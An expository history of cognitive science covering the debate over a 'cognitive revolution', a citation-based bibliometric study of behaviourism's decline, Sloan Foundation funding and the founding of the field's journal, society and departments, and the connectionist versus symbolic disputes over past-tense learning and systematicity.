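Miller preferred to call the turn to cognition a counter-revolution, since in his view the behaviourists had made the first revolution and the cognitive psychologists had brought the mind back into psychology. He thought that only American experimentalists had ever stopped studying the mind, so he saw a smaller change than the word "revolution" suggests. In *Origins of the Cognitive (R)evolution*, George Mandler (2002) described an even smaller and slower change, a gradual return to ideas that had survived outside the United States, which he traced through five conferences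 held between 1955 and 1966. He argued that behaviourism gave way because it had little to offer on the central questions of human psychology, such as memory and language, and had assumed from Watson onwards that people and animals could be studied in the same way.

Leahey, in *The Mythical Revolutions of American Psychology* (1992), went further and denied that there had been a revolution. He first asked whether behaviourism had been a paradigm. A paradigm is supposed to settle questions such as whether consciousness belongs in psychology, whether to look for explanations in the nervous system, and whether a theory can contain anything between stimulus and response. Behaviourists disagreed about such questions, including three of the leading ones, Clark Hull, Edward Tolman and Skinner.

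Leahey also could not find the anomalies. Baars had interviewed psychologists on both sides, and almost all of them talked about good experiments, but none described an unsolved puzzle that had brought behaviourism down. Leahey concluded that psychologists already committed to the cognitive approach had designed the experiments to persuade others. He also thought that most of the talk of revolution came after Kuhn's book. James Jenkins, who ran a research centre at the University of Minnesota, recalled that everybody there "toted around their little copy" of the book. Abroad, there was hardly any behaviourism to overthrow. Miller once puzzled an audience at Oxford by attacking behaviourism, and later learned that England had only three behaviourists and that none of them had attended.

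Leahey himself saw continuity. He distinguished the behaviourist schools from a broader commitment to describing, predicting and explaining behaviour, which he called "behavioralism" and dated to about 1910. Cognitive psychologists kept this commitment. Herbert Simon and Anders Ericsson wanted models explicit enough to produce the predicted behaviour from the information in the stimulus, which is close to what Watson had asked for in 1913. Mandler himself told Baars that psychologists have direct access only to other people's behaviour and that in this sense "everybody is a behaviorist today".

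This argument relies on a very broad category, since almost any psychologist who runs experiments wants to predict behaviour. In *Understanding the "Cognitive Revolution" in Psychology*, John Greenwood (1999) identified a narrower change, in the meaning of theoretical terms. A behaviourist could define hunger as the number of hours since an animal last ate, and the word then meant nothing beyond that measurement. Miller's "chunk", by contrast, refers to something inside the person and supports predictions about tasks that nobody has yet tried. Greenwood called the change a theoretical discontinuity, though he traced the cognitive tradition itself back to the 1920s. If he is right, psychologists could have kept their experimental methods, as Leahey says, and still have changed what their theories were about.

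The most dismissive view is that cognitive psychologists invented the revolution to give themselves a shared identity. Sandy Hobbs and Mecca Chiesa argued this in *The Myth of the "Cognitive Revolution"* (2011). An article in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, compares the story to the origin myths of tribes, and suggests that it lets cognitive psychologists pretend to have the unified paradigm that many in the field would like. Jenkins's memory of Kuhn's book fits this explanation. But a story that people have a motive to tell can still be partly true. Philosophy of science may not settle what happened either, because it has several accounts of what a revolution is. O'Donohue, Ferguson and Naugle used five philosophers' accounts to examine the case in *The structure of the cognitive revolution* (2003).

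### Measuring the turn

Most historians on both sides accept that, over time, fewer psychologists called themselves behaviourists and more called their work cognitive. To study how many did so and when, researchers can use bibliometrics, which measures research fields by counting authors, publications and citations. But it is hard to decide who belongs to which school, because a strict definition of behaviourism excludes well-known behaviourists and a loose one includes their opponents.

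*A Bibliometric Analysis of the Cognitive Turn in Psychology* (Engelen, Verhaegh and colleagues, 2023) sorts authors by how psychologists of the time cited them. It uses the reference lists of 332,498 English-language articles published in 529 psychology journals between 1946 and 1990. If two authors are often co-cited, meaning that they appear in the same reference lists, this suggests that other researchers saw their work as related.

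Famous authors are often cited together because so many articles cite each of them, so the researchers compared the number of co-citations with the number expected by chance. If 1,000 out of 10,000 articles cite one author and 500 cite another, about 50 would cite both by chance. If 200 do, the ratio is four. Two lesser-known authors, each cited in 100 articles, would share about one by chance, so four shared articles give them the same ratio. A program then grouped authors who had high ratios with each other into clusters, and the researchers looked at who was in each cluster and named it.

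They repeated this for nine five-year periods, each time mapping the 200 most-cited authors, then the top 800, 3,200 and 12,800. They dropped maps in which some authors had fewer than five citations. The ranges below come from comparing the maps that remained. The ages are medians for the 25 most-cited authors in each of the two schools and the 40 most-cited in the rest of psychology.

| Period | Behaviourist share of citations (%) | Cognitive share of citations (%) | Age, behaviourists | Age, cognitive | Age, others |
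|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1946–50 | 14–21 | none | 44.5 | none | 52.0 |
| 1951–55 | 18–31 | none | 48.5 | none | 55.5 |
| 1956–60 | 15–37 | none | 49.5 | none | 57.5 |
| 1961–65 | 20–38 | 13–18 | 46.5 | 47.0 | 53.5 |
| 1966–70 | 20–23 | 13–28 | 51.5 | 43.4 | 51.5 |
| 1971–75 | 19–25 | 16–26 | 54.5 | 47.5 | 53.5 |
| 1976–80 | 11–21 | 21–26 | 52.0 | 50.5 | 56.5 |
| 1981–85 | 7–11 | 21–29 | 52.5 | 53.5 | 60.5 |
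| 1986–90 | 5–9 | 23–33 | 53.5 | 57.5 | 56.5 |

Just after the war, behaviourists were a minority. Psychologists who worked on intelligence and personality tests received 35 per cent of the citations to the top 200 authors, and the behaviourists 21 per cent. Hull was the only behaviourist among the ten most-cited authors, with 511 citations to Freud's 1,017. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *The Rise and Fall of Behaviorism* (Braat, Engelen and colleagues, 2020), put the behaviourists at a similar 19 per cent of citations between 1920 and 1930.

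Even within experimental psychology, behaviourists were cited only slightly more than their colleagues. In the map of 800 authors for 1946–50, they received 14 per cent of citations, and a cluster of other experimenters, among them the Gestalt psychologists, received 12 per cent. One could argue that this is the fairer comparison, since the claim of behaviourist dominance was always about experimental psychology, and nobody expected behaviourists to dominate Freud's followers or the designers of intelligence tests. But it probably understates how far behaviourist habits had spread, because the other cluster included researchers such as S. S. Stevens, who also insisted on defining terms by measurements. Citations may also reflect the reputations of an earlier decade.

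Behaviourism was still growing when the revolution is supposed to have begun. Skinner did not enter the 20 most-cited authors until 1961–65, after Chomsky's review. Behaviourism's peak share of 38 per cent in that period should be interpreted cautiously, because it comes from the smallest map, where Miller and Bruner are in the same cluster as Hull and Skinner. In the map of 800 authors, the two groups are separate, and the behaviourists have 22 per cent and the cognitive psychologists 18 per cent.

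Engelen and colleagues found an earlier sign of the split when they looked only at articles by members of the behaviourist cluster in 1956–60. Within that group, Bruner, Miller, Chomsky and Shannon already formed one cluster and Skinner and his closest colleagues another. By 1971–75 the two schools were almost level among the top 200 authors, at 22 per cent for the cognitive psychologists and 19 for the behaviourists, but in the map of 12,800 authors the behaviourists still led by 25 per cent to 16. The best-known psychologists had changed direction before the rest, many of whom had trained as behaviourists and kept working that way.

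For the first ten years the cognitive psychologists took little of the behaviourists' share of citations. Mental testing and psychoanalysis shrank instead, with psychoanalysis falling from 15–17 per cent of citations in 1961–65 to 5–6 per cent in 1971–75. Behaviourism collapsed only after that, from 19–25 per cent to 5–9 per cent over fifteen years. By 1986–90 it was no longer a separate cluster among the top 200 authors, though Skinner was still in the top 200 because the program had put him in the cognitive cluster.

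The ages give Kuhn some support. In the early 1960s the leading cognitive psychologists were no younger than the leading behaviourists, and both groups were younger than the other leading psychologists. Both schools seem to have attracted the young after the war. The cognitive leaders were eight years younger than the behaviourists in the late 1960s and seven years younger in the early 1970s, but slightly older by the 1980s. These psychologists were already famous and mostly in their forties and fifties, so their ages are only indirect evidence of what graduate students were choosing.

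### How far to trust the maps

The dates are approximate. An article takes a few years to collect citations, so a split probably appears in the maps later than it happened among the psychologists. A reference list from 1965 may also contain work from 1930. Only the first author of each cited work counts, so a paper by Newell, Shaw and Simon adds only to Newell's total.

The cluster an author falls in also sometimes depends on the size of the map. William Estes, who used behaviourist methods early in his career and cognitive ones later, is in the behaviourist cluster in the smaller maps for 1971–75 and in the cognitive cluster in the larger ones. B. J. Winer wrote on statistical analysis, and both behaviourist and cognitive experimenters used his work. He was among the most-cited authors in the behaviourist cluster in 1971–75, and by 1981–85 he was the most-cited author in the cognitive one.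 A cluster's share therefore includes some citations that are unrelated to any view of the mind. Small gaps, such as 22 against 19 per cent, are weak evidence of a difference. The behaviourists' fall after 1975 is more reliable because it appears in maps of every size.

### The earlier studies

Researchers had tried to measure the change before, with conflicting results. Patrick Friman and colleagues (1993) counted citations to leading journals of each school between 1979 and 1988, and found that citations to the cognitive journals were rising but those to the behavioural journals were not declining. Robins, Gosling and Craik (1999), in *An empirical analysis of trends in psychology*, concluded that behavioural psychology had given way to cognitive psychology during the 1970s. American Scientist's *Psychological Science at the Crossroads* (1998), a summary of the same research, says cognitive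 psychology overtook behavioural psychology in about 1971, measured by the subjects of articles and dissertations, or about 1979, measured by citations.

Neither study could observe the beginning of the change. Both measured citations to specialist cognitive journals, which psychologists founded only in the 1970s, when the school was already big enough to fill them. Robins and colleagues' analysis of subject matter starts slightly earlier, in 1967, but relies on keywords, such as those beginning with "cognit" for the cognitive school and "conditioning" for the behaviourists. Braat and colleagues explain that this method cannot easily be extended further back because many older articles have no abstract or keywords, and a behaviourist need not put "conditioning" in a title.

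The choice of journals may also explain why Friman found no decline. Three of his four behavioural journals dealt with therapy or other applied work, where behaviourism had gained ground. Another problem, which Spear points out in *Prominent Schools or Other Active Specialties* (2007), is that Robins and colleagues plotted numbers of citations rather than percentages, and that citations to the cognitive journals made up a tiny fraction of all citations in psychology's four leading general journals. Spear thinks it is a mistake to look for a dominant school, because psychology is too divided to have one. In his view, cognitive psychology grew as a new specialty beside the others.

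### Which parts of Kuhn's story fit

Cognitive psychology rose about as fast as Kuhn would lead one to expect. It took roughly ten years to go from the first separate cluster to near parity among the most-cited authors, and for much of that time its leaders were younger than their rivals. Baars's idea of a quiet revolution reasonably describes those years.

The rest fits badly, because behaviourism was one large school among several and was still growing when it should have been in crisis. It declined a decade or more after its rival appeared, which is closer to Mandler's slow evolution. Citation counts cannot show whether behaviourists felt they were in trouble. The interviews are better evidence on that point, and they support Leahey. The counts are also irrelevant to Greenwood's claim about the meaning of theoretical terms. Neither school received as much as 40 per cent of the citations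 at any time between 1946 and 1990, so if a paradigm must be shared by nearly a whole science, psychology did not have one before or after the turn.

### Citations outside psychology

The cognitive approach appealed partly because it promised to connect psychology with other disciplines. There are signs of this in the late 1960s, when the three authors whose citations grew fastest in the cognitive cluster, Roger Brown, Chomsky and David Palermo, all worked on the psychology of language.

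But Engelen and colleagues counted each cluster's citations to journals outside psychology and found that the cognitive psychologists cited them less often than the behaviourists did. These journals received 5–9 per cent of the cognitive cluster's citations in 1961–65 and only 8–10 per cent in 1986–90, or two or three references in a typical article. Over the same years the behaviourists' share rose from 8–11 to 15–19 per cent. In the late 1980s the cognitive cluster cited each of six prominent journals in neuroscience, artificial intelligence and linguistics, including *Brain*, *Artificial Intelligence* and *Language*, no more than ten times a year on average.

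The comparison somewhat overstates how much behaviourists drew on other fields. As the general psychology journals filled with cognitive work, behaviourists had more reason to publish and read elsewhere, and some of the journals counted as outside psychology, such as *Animal Behavior*, were arguably part of it. The count also includes only journals, so it misses citations of books such as Chomsky's *Syntactic Structures* (1957). Even so, the cognitive psychologists' figure barely changed in 25 years. Although they had taken up a theory that came mainly from linguistics and computer science, they still mostly cited one another in their articles.

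## Foundation money, a journal, a society and departments, 1976 to 1990

Most cognitive psychologists worked in psychology departments and published in psychology journals, so they could go on citing mainly one another. Those who wanted to work with people from other fields often relied on foundations. The Josiah Macy Foundation supported a series of conferences on cybernetics between 1946 and 1953. The Ford Foundation paid for a committee on simulating human thinking with computers, which ran a summer institute at the RAND Corporation in 1958, according to the Social Science Research Council's *Simulation of Cognitive Processes*. Carnegie money helped open the Harvard Center. Ash (2024) points out in *What was/is "Cognitive Science" (CS)?* that the federal government and the armed services took over most support for basic research after 1945, but that smaller private foundations paid for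 many of the activities that led to cognitive science. These grants brought people together for a few days, a summer or a few years, but did not give the field a journal or any posts of its own.

The name "cognitive science" was still new, and Abrahamsen and Bechtel's *History and core themes* traces its first printed uses to two books of 1975. One, by a group at the University of California, San Diego (UCSD), ended by suggesting that linguists, psychologists and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) might be creating a new field with this name. The computer scientist Daniel Bobrow and the psychologist Allan Collins put it in the subtitle of the other. Miller remembered people at La Jolla, where UCSD is, using the name around 1960, but this date is probably too early, because the university's psychology department did not have its first chair until 1965.

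### How the Sloan Foundation chose a field

The name began to matter in 1976, when the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation in New York took an interest in the field. The foundation had just finished a programme of support for neuroscience, then a new field, and Miller considered that programme highly successful. Two of the foundation's vice-presidents, Steve White and Al Singer, thought the next step was to bridge the gap between brain and mind. They called this step "cognitive science" and set up a special programme to explore it.

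Miller heard about the programme in 1977 from Kenneth Klivington, a member of the foundation's staff. As he remembered it, Klivington had been talking to Marvin Minsky and others at MIT and was considering a recommendation that Sloan invest in AI. Miller lobbied against this, "shamelessly" by his own account, arguing that the money would go on computers and that AI was only part of a much larger movement. His timing was good, because Sloan was sensitive to accusations that it had become part of MIT's endowment.

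Miller told them that the larger movement involved at least six disciplines. He saw psychology, linguistics and computer science as central, and neuroscience, anthropology and philosophy as peripheral. His view put neuroscience at the edge of a programme that White and Singer had conceived as a link to brain research.

The familiar list of six disciplines comes partly from an argument about who should get a grant. Miller, a psychologist, did not want it all to go to AI. That doesn't make the list wrong, since researchers in all six fields were studying thought or language, and Miller believed that each field had run into problems it could not solve without the others. But he also called the division into six "institutionally convenient but intellectually awkward", and a funder's acceptance of it is poor evidence that the six had much in common.

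### The report of 1978

Sloan assembled a committee from the different fields to describe the state of cognitive science and recommend what to do. It met once, in Kansas City. Miller recalled that everyone there knew his own field and had heard of two or three interesting findings in the others. After hours of discussion, the experts became unwilling to judge any discipline but their own, so each wrote a summary of his own field. Miller, Samuel Jay Keyser and Edward Walker then patched the summaries together.

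This was multidisciplinary work in almost exactly the National Academies' sense, but the report claimed more than that for the field. Gentner (2019), in *Cognitive Science Is and Should Be Pluralistic*, quotes its statement that a common objective had brought the field into existence, "to discover the representational and computational capacities of the mind" and how the brain realises them. *Stabilizing cognition*, an article in *Theory & Psychology*, argues that the field could become an institution only because the report moved back and forth between convergence and multiplicity. The single objective and the separate summaries fit that description well. Funders could read about one science while contributors kept the methods of their own disciplines.

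The report's only figure is a hexagon with a discipline at each corner. The editors drew a line between two disciplines if a well-defined area of research already used the tools of both, and they drew eleven of the fifteen possible lines. Psycholinguistics joined psychology to linguistics, and computational linguistics joined linguistics to computer science. Cybernetics used concepts from computer science to model brain functions that neuroscientists had described. Studies of how the brain evolved joined neuroscience to anthropology. By 2003 Miller thought respectable research could be found for all fifteen pairs.

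These lines are a lenient test of integration. Two disciplines were given a line if they had an area of joint research, however few people worked in it, although Gentner notes that the report did distinguish strong links from weak ones. Each line also joins only two disciplines, so all fifteen could exist without any theory or method that three disciplines shared, and a psycholinguist might still have nothing to discuss with a specialist in the evolution of the brain. People who would not judge one another's fields could still map the connections between them because existing specialists, such as psycholinguists, had already done the joint work.

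### What the grants paid for

A second committee of experts reviewed the report, and Sloan accepted it. The foundation then gave grants to several universities, on condition that they use the money to promote communication between disciplines. UCSD used part of its grant for a conference in 1979. Michael Gazzaniga at Cornell Medical School received a smaller grant for work that became cognitive neuroscience. Sloan also helped pay for a conference in Berkeley in August 1981, according to the proceedings (Cognitive Science Society, 1981).

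Miller did not record the sums. *Cognitive science*, a short history of the field, calls them "a substantial infusion of funds". According to The Scientist's *Funding Briefs*, Sloan gave $20 million in grants a year around 1989, had more than $550 million in assets, and also paid for about 100 fellowships for young scientists. The cognitive science programme ran earlier and shared the foundation's budget with other projects, so its funding was probably small compared with what governments spent on the separate disciplines.

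A university could meet the condition on the grants with a weekly seminar at which a linguist spoke to psychologists. Nobody had to write a joint paper, learn a new method or hire anyone. Miller reported that interdisciplinary seminars, colloquia and symposia flourished for several years, and that many scholars became "familiar with and tolerant of" work in other disciplines. Familiarity and tolerance are useful, and the Kansas City meeting suggests that even familiarity was scarce. But a psychologist can be familiar with generative grammar and tolerate it without changing any of their experiments.

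Miller regretted that Sloan did not follow up the programme. He thought the contacts of the early 1980s had had a lasting effect, but acknowledged that some veterans of those years doubted whether the programme had worked, or whether there was now anything to call "cognitive science". He had come to prefer the plural, "the cognitive sciences".

Researchers could still find money for joint work, but other funders generally wanted a particular subject studied. In 1983 the Office of Naval Research sponsored a conference at UCSD through its programmes on personnel and training. According to Cole, Miyake and Newman (1983) in *Proceedings of the Conference on Joint Problem Solving and Microcomputers*, its subject grew out of a shared interest of two of the university's laboratories in using computers for learning and instruction. The James S. McDonnell Foundation gave $5,300 for a session at the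 Cognitive Science Society's 1989 meeting, as recorded in its *Support for a Cognitive Neuroscience Symposium*. The McDonnell and Pew foundations put much more, $12 million, directly into cognitive neuroscience, Pennisi reports in *Two Foundations Collaborate On Cognitive Neuroscience*. That money brought neurobiologists and cognitive scientists together, but it gave them no particular reason to involve anthropologists or philosophers.

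### The journal and the society

The journal *Cognitive Science* appeared in 1977, before Miller's committee had written its report, and its founders had a narrower group in mind. According to Gentner, the four founders were Roger Schank and Eugene Charniak, who worked in AI, and Collins and Donald Norman, psychologists who leaned strongly towards AI. She says psychologists who took up cognitive science then felt they had a lot to learn from AI.

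Schank's own work shows what the two fields could do together. He had built a program that drew inferences from English sentences, but it drew too many. At Yale, he and the psychologist Robert Abelson proposed that people understand everyday events using scripts, which are stored outlines of familiar situations. Their restaurant script has roles, such as diner and server, and scenes for entering, ordering, eating and leaving, each with its usual sequence of actions. If a story mentions only that a man ordered a hamburger, paid and went home, a program with the script can infer that he ate the hamburger, because eating comes between ordering and leaving. The script also limits the number of inferences by directing the program to events that normally happen in a restaurant. The idea had begun partly as a way to fix a program, and psychologists then designed experiments that treated it as a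 hypothesis about human memory.

The contents of the journal matched its founders' interests. Abrahamsen and Bechtel sorted the articles in the first volume by author affiliation and found eight from computer science, six from psychology and one from both. None came from a department of linguistics, philosophy, anthropology or neuroscience. Most of the articles were about computational models. Affiliations don't always reflect a person's training (Schank had held a joint appointment in linguistics and computer science at Stanford), but four of the six disciplines in Miller's hexagon were at best marginal to the journal.

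Schank, Collins and Norman incorporated the Cognitive Science Society in Massachusetts in 1979. They recruited a wider membership than the journal's first authors represented, perhaps intentionally. According to the history on the society's website, the organising committee also included linguists and philosophers. The society held its first conference at La Jolla that August, with help from UCSD's Sloan grant, and took over the journal in 1980. George Lakoff and Charles Fillmore, both linguists at Berkeley, were prominent in its early years. They belonged to a group that had broken with Chomsky over the separation of syntax from meaning, and Abrahamsen and Bechtel say these were the linguists who had most contact with the people building computer models. Chomsky had greatly influenced the other disciplines but took little from them.

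The conference programme still reflected the alliance between AI and psychology. At Berkeley in 1981, Abelson gave one of the main addresses, and a symposium on goals included talks on planning in everyday situations, informal cooperative work and everyday problem solving. Planning suited both groups because psychologists could study how people arrange a day's errands and AI researchers could write programs to do the same task.

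A society can bring such people together once a year without asking them to change jobs. A journal has more influence over how they work, because its editors and reviewers decide what counts as a good paper. To do so, they must judge work outside their own discipline, which the experts in Kansas City refused to do. Reviewers who are unsure tend to apply the standards they know. Gentner observes that people find it easier to recognise excellent work in their own area, and warns that a field with many psychologists will therefore attract more of them. In 2019 she complained that reviewers for the journal and the conference were insisting on experiments with human participants in every paper.

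Such a demand can help or harm integration, depending on how the author responds. Suppose a computer scientist submits a program that interprets ambiguous sentences, and the reviewers ask whether people find the same sentences difficult. If the author finds a psychologist to help answer the question, the paper becomes properly interdisciplinary. But the author may instead send the paper to a journal of computational linguistics, where reviewers won't ask that question, and *Cognitive Science* then loses both the paper and a possible reader. Gentner argues that a good simulation or an analysis of a large body of text should be publishable without a new experiment, and that the review boards should include members of every discipline. This would keep more authors in the journal, but it would also let them stay closer to the methods they already used.

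### UC San Diego and other programmes

UCSD had a head start in turning the field into a department. George Mandler, the first chair of its psychology department, had hired Norman, David Rumelhart and Peter Lindsay, who worked with their students to build a computer model of memory that drew on AI and linguistics. The group's 1975 book on cognition suggested a name for the field. The Sloan grant and the 1979 conference made the university a centre for the field. UCSD Cognitive Science's *Department History* describes the next ten years as a time of intense activity, in which philosophers, linguists, psychologists, computer scientists, anthropologists, sociologists and neuroscientists discovered a common interest in questions about intelligence.

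This activity led first to an interdisciplinary doctoral programme and then, in 1986, to a decision to create a department of cognitive science, which the university describes as the first in the world. Jeff Elman, who studied language and had worked with Rumelhart on network models, was a founding member, according to UC San Diego Today's *A Key Chapter in AI Began Here at UC San Diego*. Norman became the new department's first chair. He had previously chaired the psychology department, according to UC San Diego's *Don Norman*.

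*The Growth of Multidisciplinarity in the Cognitive Science Society* (Schunn et al., 1998) distinguishes disciplines that grow out of a single older one, as psychology grew out of philosophy, from those that combine several, and counts cognitive science among the latter. The department at San Diego had features of both, since its members shared questions with people from seven fields but much of its early leadership came from psychology.

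A department, unlike a society or a journal, can hire people and decide what students must learn. A psychology department may hesitate over a candidate who writes grammars and builds networks but has run few experiments, since it needs someone to teach experimental methods. A cognitive science department can choose that candidate for that mix of skills. It can also require every student to learn some programming, some linguistics and something about the brain, so that its graduates can judge work that the committee in Kansas City could not. Such training takes a long time to affect a field, because the students must first graduate, find posts and begin reviewing papers.

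At the University of Sussex, in England, philosophers including Margaret Boden and Aaron Sloman helped build a programme in cognitive studies during the 1970s. In 1987 the university opened a School of Cognitive and Computing Sciences, with Boden as its first dean. As its name shows, the school had a closer tie to computing than San Diego's department did. A school that also teaches computing has a source of income that does not depend on demand for cognitive science degrees.

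Colleges could more cheaply offer a degree made up largely of courses that other departments already taught. Vassar College, in New York State, offered an undergraduate degree in cognitive science from 1982. By 1993 there were enough such programmes for a National Science Foundation workshop to survey a sample of them (Stillings 1993, *Undergraduate Education in Cognitive Science*). Such a programme can give students a broad education, but its teachers' own departments still hire and promote them.

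Research centres have the same weakness. At Harvard, the members of Miller and Bruner's Center began by inventing and sharing techniques, but several years later they were mostly working in parallel. Stanford's Center for the Study of Language and Information, founded in 1983, grew out of a long-standing collaboration. A centre can give collaborators offices, visitors and a common seminar, but a young member who wants a permanent post usually has to satisfy a department of linguistics, philosophy or computer science.

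Nobody could hold a post in a department of cognitive science until 1986, and for years afterwards very few people could. Psycholinguists contributed a great deal to the field, but Abrahamsen and Bechtel say that few of them saw it as their main professional identity. Psychology offered far more jobs. Ash reports that the American Psychological Association grew from 4,183 members in 1945 to over 12,000 in 1960, although much of this growth was in clinical and other applied work. Someone with a new doctorate in cognitive science who wanted an academic job in 1990 would have found a handful of departments with that name and a psychology department in almost every university. They therefore had good reason to run experiments and publish them where psychologists would read them.

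## Disputes over the computational theory, 1980 to 2000

In 1980 most cognitive scientists, whatever their department, accepted that thinking consists of processing symbols by rules. Pinker and Prince, in *On Language and Connectionism*, called this theory the "central dogma" of modern cognitive science. Over the next twenty years researchers argued about whether the mind uses symbols, whether it follows rules and whether it needs internal representations at all. This mattered for the field's unity because the theory was the main thing its disciplines shared apart from their subject.

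### The theory in its mature form

Newell and Simon stated the theory most boldly in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976): "A physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action." According to the definition excerpted in Rutgers University's *Lecture 2 Quotes*, such a system is a machine that creates, modifies, copies and destroys structures made of symbols. These structures can designate objects in the outside world. According to Serendip Studio's *Physical Symbol System Hypothesis*, "necessary" meant that any system with general intelligence will prove on analysis to be a physical symbol system, and "sufficient" meant that any large enough physical symbol system can be organised to show such intelligence. The claim was empirical, and anyone who built an intelligent system without symbols would refute the claim that symbols are necessary.

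In *The Language of Thought* (1975), the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that the computational theory implies that people think in an inner language with its own words and grammar. Someone who believes that it is cold and raining has an inner sentence with that meaning, and a process that responds only to the sentence's form can derive "it is raining" from it. Fodor also argued that this language must be innate, because a child learning a word has to guess what it applies to and needs a language in which to make the guess.

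David Marr, who studied vision, distinguished three levels at which a computational process can be explained. In *Vision* (1982) he used the example of a cash register. The first level is what the register computes and why. It adds, because the rules of addition match what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't matter, and paying for them in two piles costs the same as paying for them in one. The second level is the procedure it follows. To add £1.75 and £2.50, it might start with the right-hand digits and write 5, then add 7 and 5, write 2 and carry 1, and finish with £4.25. A machine that works in binary reaches the same total by different steps. The third level is what carries out the steps, which might be cogs, transistors or a shopkeeper with a pencil.

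Marr's levels suggested a division of labour. Linguists could describe what a speaker computes, psychologists and programmers could look for the procedure, and neuroscientists could study the hardware. But the levels also gave them a reason to work separately, because a grammar could be right however the brain turned out to work.

### A network that learns the past tense

Connectionists model cognition with networks of simple units whose connection strengths are learned. In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), Rumelhart and McClelland set out to show that such a network could behave as if it followed a rule without containing one. They compared this to a honeycomb, an example they took from the psychologist Elizabeth Bates. A short rule can describe the honeycomb's regular cells, but the regularity comes from balls of wax pressing against one another.

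The way children learn past tenses looked like strong evidence that they use rules. Children first use a few common past tenses correctly, such as *came* and *went*. Later they can produce *ricked* in Berko's test, but they also start saying *comed* and *goed*, which they have not heard from adults. The correct forms return gradually over several years. Psychologists had taken the errors as a sign that the child had discovered the rule and was applying it too widely.

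Rumelhart and McClelland's network has 460 input units for the sounds of a verb's stem and 460 output units for the sounds of its past tense. Every input unit connects to every output unit. Because the units have no order, the researchers cut each word into overlapping groups of three sounds, so that *came* becomes "start-k-a", "k-a-m" and "a-m-end". Each unit stands for a sequence of three phonetic features shared by many of these groups, so what the network learns about one verb carries over to others that sound like it.

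An output unit adds up the strengths, or weights, of its connections from the active input units. If the total is *n*, the unit turns on with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(n − θ)/T))

where θ is the unit's threshold and T controls how random its behaviour is. With a threshold of 0 and T at 15, three active connections of weight 15 give a total of 45 and a 95 per cent chance of turning on. During training, the network compares its output with the correct past tense. If a unit is off when it should be on, the weights from the active inputs go up by one and the threshold goes down by one. If it is on when it should be off, the changes are reversed. This is the procedure that Rosenblatt had used for his perceptron.

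A miniature version with eight inputs and eight outputs shows where the childlike errors come from. Each input pattern has one active unit from 1 to 3, one from 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. The rule is to keep the first two and swap 7 with 8, so 2-5-8 becomes 2-5-7. Of the 18 possible patterns, Rumelhart and McClelland made 1-4-7 an exception, like an irregular verb, by having it stay the same. They first trained the network on just 2-5-8 and the exception, and after 20 rounds it got each output unit right nearly 90 per cent of the time. They then trained it on all 18 patterns. After ten rounds it was swapping the 7 in the exception too, because 17 of every 18 examples pushed the shared weights towards swapping. After 40 rounds it still got the exception wrong more than half the time. Once it made few mistakes on the regular patterns, the exception had more influence on the weights, and after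 500 rounds the network was nearly always right.

The full network went through the same stages. Rumelhart and McClelland first trained it on ten common verbs, eight of them irregular, presenting each ten times. They then added 410 verbs, 334 of them regular, and trained it for another 190 rounds. For about 20 rounds it favoured forms such as *gived* over the correct ones, and then slowly recovered. It also reproduced some finer details of children's speech, such as the increase in errors like *ated* relative to errors like *eated* as training went on. On 86 verbs not used in training, it got over 90 per cent of the phonetic features right, and it correctly produced *wept* and *clung*.

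### Pinker and Prince's objections

Getting 90 per cent of features right is less impressive than it sounds, since guessing gives 50 per cent and a few wrong features can spoil a word. Pinker and Prince counted whole words and found that the network failed on 24 of the 72 new regular verbs. It produced no clear answer for six of them, including *jump* and *soak*. For others it produced *membled* instead of *mailed*, *toureder* instead of *toured* and *typeded* instead of *typed*. An adult can add the regular ending to any verb, however odd it sounds, because the rule applies to stems in general. The network cannot represent "any stem", so it can fail when a new verb has too little in common with those it has learned.

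The network also has nothing that stands for a particular word. *Ring* and *wring* sound alike, so they give the network the same input, and it cannot learn that the past tense of one is *rang* and the other *wrung*. It could, however, learn to reverse all words, turning *pit* into *tip*, as easily as it could learn to copy them. No human language forms words by reversing them, and Pinker and Prince thought a theory of language learning should explain why.

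They also noted that the three endings in *walked*, *jogged* and *sweated* follow almost the same pattern as those in *hawks*, *dogs* and *hoses*, and as possessives like *Pat's* and *George's*. A linguist can state the pattern once, as a fact about English sounds. If a separate network handled each ending, each network would have to learn the pattern from scratch, and the resemblance between the endings would be a coincidence.

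Pinker and Prince's objection about children was more damaging still, because Rumelhart and McClelland had offered the network as an account of how children learn. The network began making errors exactly when its training changed from 20 per cent regular verbs to 80 per cent. Pinker and Prince checked records of children's speech and found that regular verbs stayed close to half of the children's verb vocabulary before and after the errors began. Plurals are even harder to explain by a change in the input. Most common nouns have regular plurals, so irregular ones never dominate a child's vocabulary. Yet one boy, Adam, said *feet* nine times in the recordings before he first said *foots*.

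Pinker and Prince thought some of the similarities between the network and children were real. They described a rule-learning program that keeps several candidate rules, strengthens those that fit more verbs and lets the rules compete. It would make some of the errors that the network and children share, so those errors alone could not show that children learn as a network does. But the program was only a sketch, and they admitted that no existing rule theory was as explicit as the network.

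Some of the faults were specific to this network, and later modellers tried other ways of coding sounds, extra layers of units and more gradual training. Pinker developed a theory with two mechanisms, a rule that produces regular forms and an associative memory that stores irregular ones. *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections* (McClelland and Patterson, 2002) set out how to test the theories against each other. If Pinker is right, children should acquire the regular ending suddenly and apply it regardless of a verb's sound or meaning, and brain damage should be able to impair the rule separately. Connectionists would expect the opposite in each case. McClelland and Patterson concluded that the evidence favoured the connectionists. Seidenberg and Plaut had also built network models, but in *Quasiregularity and Its Discontents* (2014) they were less sure who had won. They thought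 the debate's lasting effect was to make researchers pay more attention to the statistical patterns in the language that people hear.

### Whether networks can explain structured thought

Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made a more general case against networks in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They pointed out that people who can think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John", a property they called systematicity. A tourist who has memorised a phrasebook may know one sentence and not the other, but nobody's native language or thought is like that. A symbol theory explains systematicity by giving both thoughts the same parts and the same way of combining them. In a network with one unit for each whole thought, either unit could exist without the other. Someone could train the network to have both thoughts or, just as easily, only one, so its design does not explain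 why minds always have both.

Fodor and Pylyshyn expected connectionists to respond by building networks whose representations have parts. They thought this would only show how a brain might implement a symbol system, which is a discovery about Marr's hardware level. The dispute was therefore about whether a network could represent structure without containing symbols.

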